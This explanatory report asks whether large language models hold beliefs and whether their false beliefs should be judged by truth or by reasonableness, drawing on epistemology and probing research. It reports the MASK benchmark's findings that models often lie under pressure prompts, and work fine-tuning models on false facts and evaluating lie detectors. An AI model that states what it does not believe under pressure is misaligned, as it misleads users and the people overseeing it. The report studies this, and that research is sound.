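# Which Falsehoods Should a Large Language Model Believe? Judging the Reasonableness of a Model's Beliefs

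## What does it mean for a language model to believe something?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A model learns to predict text from an enormous body of existing writing, called its corpus. Some of that writing is wrong, some is out of date, and some gives only one side of a dispute. A careful person who had read only the same text would also form some false beliefs through no fault of their own. So when a model gets something wrong, the cause may be how it learned or what it had to learn from. Researchers have mostly measured accuracy, which is how well beliefs match the facts. In what follows, reasonableness means how well beliefs match what the believer's evidence supports, whether or not they are true. Both measures apply only to beliefs, and philosophers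 and computer scientists disagree about whether a language model has any.

Developers make a chatbot in two stages (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). In pre-training, a neural network processes websites, books, articles and code, often trillions of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first with example conversations and then with ratings of its responses by people or other AI systems. The training text ends at a cutoff date. A model with a March cutoff was not trained on the result of an election that June, so it can only extrapolate unless the prompt (the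 text a user supplies) contains the result.

### Beliefs, lies and guesses

In this report, a belief is a state that represents something as true and guides what the model says and does. This definition does not assume that the model is conscious. A credence is the strength of a belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France believes very firmly that it is, which is different from believing that there is a 99% chance that it is.

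False beliefs are only one source of false statements. A model that gives the wrong year for a treaty may believe that year, may believe the right one and be lying, or may have no settled view and be guessing, and its answer can look the same in all three cases.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed a test to distinguish these cases. They count a statement as a lie if it differs from what the model believes and the model intends the receiver to accept it. They define inaccuracy as having a false belief. Each of their 1,500 examples pairs a proposition whose truth value is known with neutral questions about it and a "pressure prompt", which gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as a press statement to write. They asked the neutral question three times, added two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions, and recorded "no belief" where the answers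 conflicted or showed no knowledge. They measured honesty by comparing the neutral answer with the pressured one, and accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the facts.

Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Among ten prominent models, the share of lies ran from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These rates likely overstate how often models lie in ordinary use, since the prompt writers worked adversarially against a list of 2024 models, according to Scale Labs, part of the company that helped build the test. The labels are also rough. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), an automated rater that read whole transcripts often found lies in answers that MASK had marked honest. Some models also score much higher than others. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026)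 gives honesty scores of around 45% for several models and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b. These problems don't undermine the distinction between accuracy and honesty. A model can honestly report a false belief, and the remaining question is then whether it should have had that belief.

### Does predicting text leave room for belief?

Sceptics think the word "belief" doesn't apply to language models. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch together word sequences by probability, without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan compared them to an encyclopedia in 2022, pointing out that nobody thinks an encyclopedia literally knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda, even though it contains that information.

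Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that the sceptics confuse a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but she still has beliefs about companies because she needs them to make a profit. Likewise, keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict the next word. Millière and Buckner say the sceptics commit the "redescription fallacy" by inferring that a system trained for prediction does nothing but predict. There is also some direct evidence, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. Researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and they could work out the contents of each square from the model's internal states with an error rate of 1.7%, although nobody had given it the rules or a board.

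That reply seems right, but it shows only that models may represent the world. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that belief requires more than representation. Beliefs are also held to a standard of truth. If someone who isn't a chef imagines being head chef at a French restaurant, nothing is wrong with the imagining, but if they believe it, the belief is defective just because it is false.

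Hofweber and colleagues then argue that the internal states of a model that has only been pre-trained are not beliefs. Those states may represent the world, and may often do so correctly, but falsehood alone does not make them defective. Training shaped them to match the text, so if a simple but false picture of the world predicts the corpus better than a true one, a model that learns the false picture has done what it was trained to do.

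Developers could change that in three ways. They can reward truthful answers in post-training, so that training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness. They can connect the model to a camera or another form of perception, whose function is to show how things are. Or they can deliberately choose training text for its truth, since a corpus that just happens to be true gives the model's states no new function. Hofweber and colleagues admit that the details are unsettled. For instance, human raters reward answers they believe are true, even when those answers are false.

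The investor example gives some reason to doubt this argument, since her beliefs serve profit but are still beliefs. The argument depends on whether a state can have truth as its standard when it has been useful only as a means to something else. We can leave this open for most chatbots, because their post-training usually rewards truthfulness among other things. It matters more for base models. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, a base model that repeats a myth from its corpus is neither reasonable nor unreasonable. They call such a system "arational" and give a toaster as an example.

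### Coherence and credence

Hofweber and colleagues hold that once a model has beliefs, those beliefs ought to be coherent, meaning that they should agree with one another by the rules of logic and probability. Two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, so a model whose states aim at truth falls short whenever it has both. A pure text predictor, by contrast, would be right to reproduce contradictions, because the text it learns from is full of them, unlike the world people learn from.

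For degrees of belief they need a way to get from the probabilities of words to the strength of a belief in a whole proposition. Their proposal is to ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and compute

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here cr(p) is the model's credence in p, as(p) is the total probability of replies that assent ("yes", "indeed") and ds(p) is the total probability of replies that dissent. Dividing by the sum of as(p) and ds(p) excludes replies that do neither, such as refusals to answer. Suppose a model is asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and it gives assenting replies a probability of 0.72, dissenting replies 0.08 and all other replies 0.20. Its credence that Canberra is the capital is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9.

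Now suppose that the same method, applied to "Canberra is not the capital of Australia", gives 0.3. The two credences are incoherent, because they add up to 1.2 when they should add up to 1. The philosopher James Joyce showed in 1998 why this matters to someone who aims at truth. We can measure the error of each credence by its squared distance from the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one) and add the errors up. The pair 0.9 and 0.3 has a total error of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 if Canberra is the capital and 0.81 + 0.49 = 1.30 if it is not. The coherent pair 0.8 and 0.2 has a smaller total error in both cases, 0.08 and 1.28. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a smaller total error whichever propositions are true.

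The formula measures what a model reveals when asked, so it fails for a model that lies. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street raise a more basic doubt, which Millière and Buckner summarize as a "bridging problem". The probability of the word "yes" is a fact about text, and it is unclear what justifies treating it as confidence in a proposition. Incoherence is also hard to interpret, because a model with contradictory beliefs may be irrational or may have faithfully learned contradictory text, and with an ordinary corpus nobody can easily tell which. Coherence is also only one part of reasonableness. Hofweber and colleagues do not apply norms for updating on evidence to present models, because they find it unclear what a model's evidence would be.

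### Reading beliefs from the inside

Some researchers try to read a model's beliefs from its internal computations rather than its answers. As a model processes a sentence, each of its several dozen layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations near the end of statements they know to be true or false, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to output a number close to 1 for the truths and close to 0 for the falsehoods. The probe receives only the activations, not the words. If it also sorts statements about new topics correctly, the activations would seem to contain something like a judgment of truth.

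Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes of this kind on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. The probes were right 81–83% of the time on plain scientific statements, but only 37–41% of the time on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Accuracy on the negated sentences rose only to 53–60% after the researchers added the plain versions of those sentences and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set. They concluded that the probes had probably found some property that correlates with truth in simple sentences.

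One candidate on their list is "true and commonly believed". Researchers can train probes only on statements they can confidently label true or false, and common opinion is nearly always right about those. A probe that detected common opinion instead of truth would therefore pass the usual tests but misclassify popular falsehoods, which are the cases of most interest here.

The negation failure now looks less general than it did in 2023. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute it more to the model than to the method. Probes trained on plain sentences failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded for all six in the much stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though success meant only beating chance. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that in one model, probes get negated sentences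 almost perfectly backwards in the early layers and right in the middle layers. Probes still weaken when checking a statement takes several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany. They can also fail when a comparison is reversed. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that published probes trained on "larger than" statements scored 0.07 in a smaller model and 0.55 in a larger one on "smaller than" statements.

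A probe can be accurate without detecting a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster does well by predicting the opposite of what the uncle says, so every forecast depends on the uncle's opinion but none of them matches it. For a state to count as the model's belief, the model has to use it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found models that fail this condition. Probes could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in all six base models he studied, but several of the models did not use that information in their answers until post-training corrected this, so as base models they met only half of the definition above.

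### Do beliefs predict behaviour?

Another approach is to ignore a model's internals and ask whether attributing beliefs to it helps predict what it will do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three settings: deciding whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease, judging whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and forecasting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For each case they collected three reports of probability (one of them a plain number) and thirteen yes-or-no decisions.

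They then supposed that a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's credence, underlay all 16. If so, it should be possible to estimate that number from some of the responses and use it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in responses. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For the best models, simply asking for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance, which is encouraging if one wants an easy way to measure a credence.

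Smolin and Wilder also posed the same decision in different words. A rule to act whenever the probability exceeds one third, a statement that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and an offer of a bet at 2:1 should all lead someone who weighs only expected gains and losses to the same choice. Weaker models were often more reluctant to act when the decision was worded as a bet, but the strongest models showed little of this difference.

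These results bear on instability, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to model belief. A slight change of wording can change a model's answer, and a state that depends so much on wording hardly counts as a belief. They suggest two replies but leave the question open. Each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, may produce the varying answers. Smolin and Wilder offer some support for the first reply. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning preceded them, so a credence belongs partly to the conversation and partly to the underlying model. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another account, in which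 the believer is a character. On this account, pre-training teaches a model many characters, and post-training selects and refines one, the assistant, which has its own beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all of these numbers and still deny that they show belief. Their tests cover one-off decisions about a yes-or-no unknown, and measuring how deeply a model holds a belief takes other experiments. But a number that reliably predicts what a model will say and do is enough to start judging reasonableness, whether or not we call it a belief. The main tests compare a model's responses with one another, so a model could easily pass them even if it consistently overestimated every patient's risk of kidney disease.

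## Why do researchers test a model's beliefs for truth and not for reasonableness?

A model that overestimates every patient's risk can still be coherent, so judging its beliefs means comparing them with something outside the model, either the facts or the evidence the model had. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) considered both in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* and chose the facts, mostly for practical reasons. They grant that reasonableness may be the more appealing standard on purely philosophical grounds.

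### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein asked when a pattern inside a model counts as a belief. Bets can help reveal what a person believes. Someone offered a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows will show which they think is more likely. But a language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about money. So they suggest looking inside the model for a representation of truth, an internal way of marking sentences as true or false that helps determine what the model writes.

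They give four criteria, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. Accuracy requires that the beliefs a probe reads from the representation are mostly true, on questions the model should be expected to get right. Coherence requires that those beliefs fit together logically and stay the same when sentences are reworded. Uniformity requires that the same method of reading beliefs works across subjects, so that a probe trained on sentences about cities also works on sentences about plants. Use requires that the model relies on the representation when it produces text. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that belief.

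Herrmann and Levinstein considered replacing accuracy with reasonableness as one of their four criteria, but decided against it. They also left open how a model's beliefs should change when it receives new evidence, which is a large part of reasonableness.

### The case for accuracy

Herrmann and Levinstein start from the success of language models. The models can write code and play decent chess, and one explanation is that they represent many things correctly. If a model's representations were mostly wrong and this made no difference to its performance, there would be little point in calling them beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein add that merely reasonable beliefs don't explain success. For example, a traveller may reasonably trust last year's timetable and still miss the train.

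This is right about the one train. But reasonableness helps explain how a believer came to have true beliefs and whether it is likely to get more of them. A traveller who checks timetables will catch more trains than one who guesses. The argument from success requires only that many of a model's beliefs are true, so it gives no reason to treat each false one as a fault.

Their next premise is that researchers can check truth, at least on settled questions such as what the capital of France is. They write that the right test questions are ones where the testers know the answer and are confident that the model "will or should have true beliefs" given its training data. This requires the testers to judge whether the data supports a claim well enough that a model trained on it can be expected to believe the claim. Testing for accuracy therefore depends to some extent on judging reasonableness,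 but only in easy cases. Testers can tell that the data supports Paris being the capital of France without reading all of it. Working out what the same data supports on a disputed question is much harder.

Herrmann and Levinstein's last premise is that "it's hard to know what identifiable falsehoods an LLM should reasonably believe" after it has read most of the high-quality internet. They say little in defence of this, but there is a good reason to accept it. An identifiable falsehood is a claim that testers can show to be false. The proof is probably online, and a model that has read most of the good internet has probably read it. So it would be unreasonable for the model to believe most of the falsehoods that testers can identify. There are exceptions, such as claims first refuted after the training cutoff, but finding them takes detailed knowledge of the training corpus. This makes reasonableness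 laborious to test, but it doesn't show that such a test is impossible. Herrmann and Levinstein say only that reasonableness is "generally much harder to test for than truth".

Hofweber and colleagues' view of belief suggests a less practical argument for accuracy. If truth is the standard that belief has to meet, then a false belief is defective however good the evidence for it was. But a believer can hold a defective belief without being at fault, and philosophers who study justified belief disagree about the extent to which this is possible.

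### What Herrmann and Levinstein concede

Descartes imagined a powerful demon that deceived him about everything. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that developers can now play the demon, because they control a model's evidence through its training text and prompts. Developers could trick even a model that drew sensible conclusions from everything it read. Its beliefs would be very inaccurate, but they might still be reasonable. Researchers have since tried this on a small scale by fine-tuning models on false facts to see how deeply the models would come to believe them (*Believe It or Not*, 2025).

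Herrmann and Levinstein also allow in a footnote that a reasonableness criterion may be more worthwhile for models trained on specially curated or synthetic text, since those models could end up with beliefs that are not at all accurate. They prefer accuracy most strongly for large models trained on ordinary text, where the evidence usually matches the facts.

The argument also concerns how to find a model's beliefs, which is a separate task from judging them. Once a probe is accurate on easy questions and meets the other criteria, researchers can apply it to harder questions. If it then indicates that the model believes something false, they can treat that as a discovery about the model rather than evidence against the probe. Herrmann and Levinstein have this in mind when they call true beliefs a "pragmatic starting point" and look forward to detecting systematically false ones. Their argument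 does not rule out also asking whether those false beliefs would be reasonable.

### Two principles of charity

Philosophers faced a similar choice in the 1970s. Donald Davidson asked how we could understand a speaker whose language we don't know. We need to know what the speaker believes to work out what their sentences mean, and vice versa. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, is to interpret speakers as having true beliefs, or at least beliefs that we think are true, wherever this is plausible. In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and a friend admires the "handsome yawl". If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, they probably use the word "yawl" differently from us and aren't mistaken about the boat.

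Herrmann and Levinstein connect accuracy with this principle and apply both only to suitable questions. An interpreter would start by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, but would not assume that the speaker is right about monetary policy.

In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn denies that interpretation needs charity. He argues that if Davidson were right, traditional sceptical worries, such as whether there is an external world, would not arise, and that this is absurd. The demon's victim is a similar case, because we can easily imagine someone whose beliefs are nearly all false. Herrmann and Levinstein can accept most of this, because they defend accuracy as a useful way to find beliefs and call the alternative philosophically tenable.

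David Lewis had a different principle of charity. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his whole history, and asks what those facts imply about his beliefs. Lewis thinks it more charitable to allow for the life Karl has led than to give him the same beliefs as ours. We should not credit him with beliefs he has had no reason to share. Where his evidence and training would have led us into a mistake, or ought to have, we should assume that he made it too.

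Lewis also suggests a more exact version. There must be some common inductive method, M, which is a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, such that

M(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs

M(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

Suppose Karl learned everything he knows about medicine from 1970s textbooks. Under crude charity, we would interpret him as believing, as we do, that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers, while under Lewis's version we would interpret him as blaming stress and acid. If we replace Karl with a language model, and his life history with a corpus and a prompt, Lewis's version becomes very close to the standard of reasonableness. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same connection in another footnote, where they describe Lewis's principle as closer to the criterion they rejected.

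Lewis could use this standard because he was asking how the physical facts determine what Karl believes. He wasn't proposing a practical method, so it didn't matter to him that nobody could ever collect those facts. Language models are closer to his thought experiment than people are. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) notes that interpreting an AI system is "more of a real-life task", since we can have near-full knowledge of the computations it performs. Its developer may also have the entire training corpus on file, and nobody has a record like that for a human being.

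A bigger problem is that Karl's training may have changed his inductive method as well as his evidence, which is why Lewis writes "approximately." For example, Karl may or may not have learned to beware of hasty generalization. The two are even harder to separate for a language model, because the same training supplies the evidence and shapes how the model draws conclusions from it. When a model makes an error, we would have to decide whether the error came from M or from the evidence.

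Lewis's later work also gives reasonableness a smaller role than the 1974 paper might suggest. Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that the main constraint became fit, meaning that the beliefs and desires we assign must match how a person's states respond to evidence and lead to behaviour. When several quite different assignments fit equally well, we prefer attitudes that would be "reasonable for one who has lived the life that she has lived". Elliott adds that Lewis never expected people to be ideally rational, only rational enough to make sense. Lewis's work therefore better supports using reasonableness alongside tests of use than using it alone.

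Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, thinks that some standard of reasonableness is unavoidable. We can explain any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences to an agent. To rule out those explanations, Wilder compares the agent's beliefs with those a rational agent ought to form in the circumstances. If Wilder is right, researchers who infer beliefs from behaviour already rely on some idea of reasonableness, even if they test only for accuracy.

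### Truth and common opinion

Accuracy has a serious problem of its own. Researchers can test it only on questions whose answers they know, which excludes much of philosophy and economics, predictions about the future, and any scientific claim that isn't fully settled. Herrmann and Levinstein, who describe the problem in detail, give examples such as "humans have free will" and "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins". Chalmers raises the same difficulty for probes in general. Researchers know what is on every square of an Othello board, but the truth is much harder to establish in realistic cases.

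Common opinion is nearly always right on settled questions, so a probe meant to detect truth can detect common opinion instead. Herrmann and Levinstein mention other properties that coincide with truth on these questions, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by the scientific community. Suppose a test contains 1,000 settled claims and common opinion is right about 980 of them. A probe that perfectly tracks common opinion scores 98%, while one that noisily tracks what the model takes to be true scores 95%. Anyone choosing by accuracy would wrongly pick the first probe and be misled on all 20 popular errors.

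Herrmann and Levinstein reply that accuracy was always meant to be used with other criteria. Those criteria help, but perhaps not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves say that "believed by most Westerners" can satisfy coherence. It could also satisfy uniformity, since people have opinions about cities and plants alike, and a model might well use it when generating text. To tell truth from common opinion, researchers need claims on which the two differ, and the most useful are widely accepted falsehoods. A test of reasonableness needs many of the same claims. It also needs a judgment about whether the model ought to believe them, so it is still harder to build, but by less than the original argument suggests.

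*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) shows how such a test can work. The researchers had models play historical figures such as Darwin, and compared two sets of statements that are false by today's standards. The figure would probably have believed one set (e.g. "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves") and rejected the other. In Llama 3.3 70B, playing the role lowered the probe's scores less for the falsehoods the figure would have believed. This held for all 15 personas, whether the researchers used a prompt or fine-tuning. Since all the statements are false, the scores evidently reflect something besides present-day truth.

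They do not show that the model adopted Darwin's beliefs. Fine-tuning a model to speak in character raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play changes what a model says much more than what it represents as true. They also warn that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, instead of belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) addresses that worry with test sets in which the true answer is the less likely one.

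### Does predicting flawed text reward true beliefs?

The argument from success also depends on what a model is succeeding at. In pre-training the task is to predict text, and the text contains errors. Imagine that 100 passages in a corpus give the year of a battle. In 80 of them the year is wrong, in 20 it is right, and nothing in the surrounding text indicates which is which. Training penalizes the model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the year that actually appeared. If the model gives 0.8 to the wrong year and 0.2 to the right one, its average penalty is

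−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

If it gives 0.8 to the right year and 0.2 to the wrong one, the average penalty is

−(0.8 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.8) ≈ 1.33

Training therefore favours the model that expects the error.

Herrmann and Levinstein's reply to the sceptics also applies here. A model, like the investor, may track truth as a means to some other goal. It is also possible to expect an error without believing it. A historian of astronomy can predict that a medieval treatise will put the earth at the centre of the universe without thinking that the treatise is right. Suppose careful histories give the right year of the battle and hastily written websites give the wrong one. A model that represents both the true year and the habits of each kind of writer could bring its penalty close to zero, and so do better than either model above.

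This is a good reply when the corpus contains such clues. It fails if all 100 passages give the wrong year, because representing the right year would not improve the model's predictions. A careful human who read those passages would get the year wrong too. So the argument that true beliefs explain success is weakest where the corpus is wrong throughout, which is also where a false belief is most likely to be reasonable.

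### How other researchers have used the criteria

Other researchers have mostly applied or extended the criteria in Herrmann and Levinstein's paper (*Minds and Machines*, 2025) without disputing the choice of accuracy. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested models on all four criteria. In large models, accuracy was strong, and changing activations along the directions the probes had found reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects. This is the most direct evidence so far that models can meet the criteria, but a model could meet them and still have many false beliefs, reasonable or unreasonable, outside the test questions.

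Other researchers have concentrated on use, meaning whether a model acts on its beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes tests in which a model states its belief in one conversation and makes a decision in another, and researchers check whether the two agree. These tests need only the model's outputs, so they also work on models whose internals are secret. Herrmann and Levinstein had doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs from behaviour alone, but Smolin and Wilder successfully predicted decisions from a single hidden credence, which gives some reason to be more optimistic.

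*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a requirement that comes closer to testing for reasonableness. A probe should abstain on statements that are neither true nor false, and on statements that the model could not have learned from its training data. The second part requires researchers to ask what evidence the model had, if only to establish that it had none. Similarly, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest in a footnote testing calibration with claims that no model could reasonably believe outright, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way".

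People can judge what the evidence supports more easily when all of it is in the prompt, because they can read a few sentences and decide how confident a model should be. Nobody can do that with most of the internet. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that language models were confident and accurate when given correct evidence, but responded inconsistently when the evidence conflicted.

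## When is a false belief reasonable?

To say how a model should respond to its evidence, we need to know when evidence makes a belief reasonable, even if the belief is false. Suppose a station clock that has kept good time for years stops at 9:10 one night. A passenger looks at it at 9:40 the next morning and believes it is 9:10. The belief is false, but the passenger has not reasoned badly, and most philosophers would call the belief justified.

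The passenger would lose this justification on seeing a notice that the clock is broken, or a phone that shows the right time. Both are defeaters, information that removes or weakens the support for a belief. The notice is what the philosopher John Pollock called an undercutting defeater, because it removes the reason to trust the clock without indicating what time it is. The phone is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence for a different time.

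### Evidence and reliability

Evidentialism holds that justification depends only on evidence. Feldman and Conee (1985) argue in *Evidentialism* that an attitude towards a proposition (belief, disbelief or suspended judgment) is justified for someone at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence that person has then. For example, nobody has evidence about whether the number of ducks in the world is odd or even, so everyone should suspend judgment about it. If belief comes in degrees, stronger evidence calls for stronger belief. The passenger has seen a clock face and knows the clock has a good record, so the belief fits the passenger's evidence.

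Feldman and Conee hold that a belief can be justified or unjustified even if the believer has no control over it. A paranoid man may be unable to stop believing that someone is spying on him. He doesn't deserve blame for this, but the belief is still unjustified. A model can't choose what training does to it, and its beliefs could be unjustified in the same way.

Feldman and Conee also don't think it matters how someone came by the evidence. Hilary Kornblith described a physicist so arrogant that he doesn't hear a colleague's devastating objection to his paper. Kornblith thinks the physicist's belief in his theory is now unjustified. Feldman and Conee reply that if he really noticed nothing, his evidence hasn't changed, and neither has his justification, whatever we think of his character. By the same reasoning, a developer's careless choice of corpus would not make a model's beliefs unreasonable.

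According to reliabilism, whether a belief is justified depends instead on how it was formed. Goldman (1979), in *What is Justified Belief?*, observed that the ways of forming beliefs that we criticize, such as wishful thinking and hasty generalization, often lead to error, while those we trust, such as perception, memory and good reasoning, usually lead to truth. He concluded that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. The process needn't be perfect, so some justified beliefs are false. Reading station clocks usually gives the right time, so the passenger's belief is justified on this theory too.

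Reasoning needs a weaker test, because even perfect reasoning can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if enough of the beliefs it produces are true when the beliefs it starts from are true. A conclusion reached by such a process is justified if the starting beliefs were justified.

The two theories treat forgotten evidence differently. Someone may believe that Lincoln was born in 1809 and have no idea where they learned it. Goldman holds that the belief can still be justified, because justification depends on the belief's history. An evidentialist has to find something that supports the belief now. Language models are often in the same position as this person, since a model may retain a fact without being able to identify the documents it learned the fact from.

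Reliabilism also has a problem, because it can be unclear which process produced a belief. Feldman and Conee imagine a man called Jones who sees a glowing disc from his window at night. It is a luminous frisbee, and he clearly remembers giving one to his daughter, but he likes the idea of visiting aliens and manages to believe that he is seeing a flying saucer. The process that produced his belief was reliable if we describe it as vision, but unreliable if we describe it as ignoring obvious evidence in favour of an exciting idea.

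### The new evil demon problem

In *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, Lehrer and Cohen (1983) use a version of Descartes' skeptical demon to argue against reliabilism. Suppose a demon or a malevolent scientist has made our perception, memory and reasoning unreliable, but everything seems to us just as it does now. They say our beliefs would be just as justified as if there were no demon. If so, a belief can be justified even though an unreliable process produced it.

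Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* gives a version with two characters. Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about it. Vicki has exactly the same experiences, but she is floating in a vat and a computer is feeding them to her. Nearly all her beliefs about her surroundings are false, but she responds to her experiences just as Norma does. Stewart Cohen wrote in 1984 that someone whose belief fits the evidence is not responsible for "circumstances beyond his ken" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*).

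Evidentialists can easily agree that Vicki is justified, but they have trouble explaining how justification relates to truth if nearly all of someone's justified beliefs can be false. Feldman and Conee say that evidence makes a belief probable in some sense, but admit that this connection may be less clear than one would hope.

Some reliabilists deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified. Graham, following Ernest Sosa, calls this the "heroic" response. Its defenders say that justification is supposed to be a good route to truth, and Vicki's way of forming beliefs is a hopeless one. They still usually grant that she is rational.

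Other reliabilists try to count Vicki's beliefs as justified by measuring reliability somewhere other than in her vat. In 1979 Goldman suggested measuring it in surroundings that nobody has deliberately arranged to match or contradict people's beliefs. Graham objects that if a benevolent God had made our senses reliable, this proposal would leave us with no justified beliefs. Goldman also considered measuring reliability in the actual world and, later, in "normal worlds", meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Perception is reliable in both, so both versions count Vicki's beliefs as justified. But if aliens accurately detected their surroundings by clairvoyance, their beliefs would seem justified too, and both versions count those beliefs as unjustified because clairvoyance doesn't work in our world or in normal ones. Goldman gave up the normal-worlds version in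 1988.

Goldman then distinguished strong from weak justification. A belief is strongly justified only if the process behind it is reliable where the believer is, and weakly justified if the process is unreliable but the believer is blameless. Laurence BonJour objected that this gives Vicki a different kind of justification from ours, whereas the intuition was that she is as justified as we are. Sosa's proposal allows for that intuition. It assesses a belief both by how well the believer's methods work where the believer is and by how well they work in our world, and Vicki does as well as Norma on the second test.

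*A New Response to the New Evil Demon Problem* (Baysan, 2017) argues that reliabilists don't need any of these changes, because reliability is a disposition. Just as a glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, a process that tends to produce true beliefs may keep that tendency in a vat that prevents it from producing them.

### Justified or only excused?

Timothy Williamson rejects the intuition about Vicki for a different reason. He holds that a belief is justified only if it amounts to knowledge. Nobody can know something false, so on this view there are no justified false beliefs, and even the passenger's belief about the time is at best excused. Similarly, a driver who speeds because the speedometer is faulty has still broken the rule, but has a good excuse.

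Williamson explains excuses with three norms, which Dykstra discusses in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?* The primary norm is to believe only what you know. The secondary norm is to be generally disposed to do so. The tertiary norm is to believe what someone with that disposition would believe in your situation. A belief that satisfies the primary norm is justified, and one that satisfies only the tertiary norm is excused. Vicki's belief is excused because someone with that disposition would also hold it in the vat.

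Both the account of excuses and the argument for it are disputed. Jessica Brown has presented cases against the account, and Heil discusses them in *Finding Excuses for J=K*. According to Dykstra, Williamson relies on beliefs that seem unjustified but satisfy the tertiary norm, and these beliefs don't satisfy the norm once it is stated more carefully. Dykstra concludes that they give no reason to deny that satisfying the norm makes a belief justified.

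Most philosophers in this dispute can agree that Vicki believes what her evidence supports, even if they disagree about whether to call her belief "justified". Littlejohn treats reasonableness as a crucial part of some standard excuses, and the heroic reliabilists already grant that Vicki is rational. Philosophers may still disagree about what her evidence is. Williamson identifies evidence with knowledge, so Norma, who knows that she is in a park, has more evidence than Vicki does.

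### A corpus that is false throughout

Herrmann and Levinstein compared developers with Descartes' demon, and we can use this comparison to apply these theories to a model. Suppose a developer rewrites an entire corpus so that it consistently describes a false world, with the wrong capitals, dates and physical laws. Encyclopedias, maps and news reports all list Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the text contains no evidence of the deception. A model trained on this corpus in the usual way believes that Sydney is the capital.

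| Theory | Is the belief justified? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentialism | Yes | Everything the model has read supports it. |
| Simple reliabilism | No | Learning from this corpus produces mostly false beliefs. |
| Reliability in unmanipulated surroundings | Yes | Learning from text that nobody has tampered with produces mostly true beliefs. |
| Reliability in the actual world | Probably | Most models learn from text that is mostly true. |
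| Strong and weak justification | Only weakly | The process is unreliable, but the model is not to blame. |
| Williamson's view | No, but perhaps excused | The belief is false, so it isn't knowledge. |

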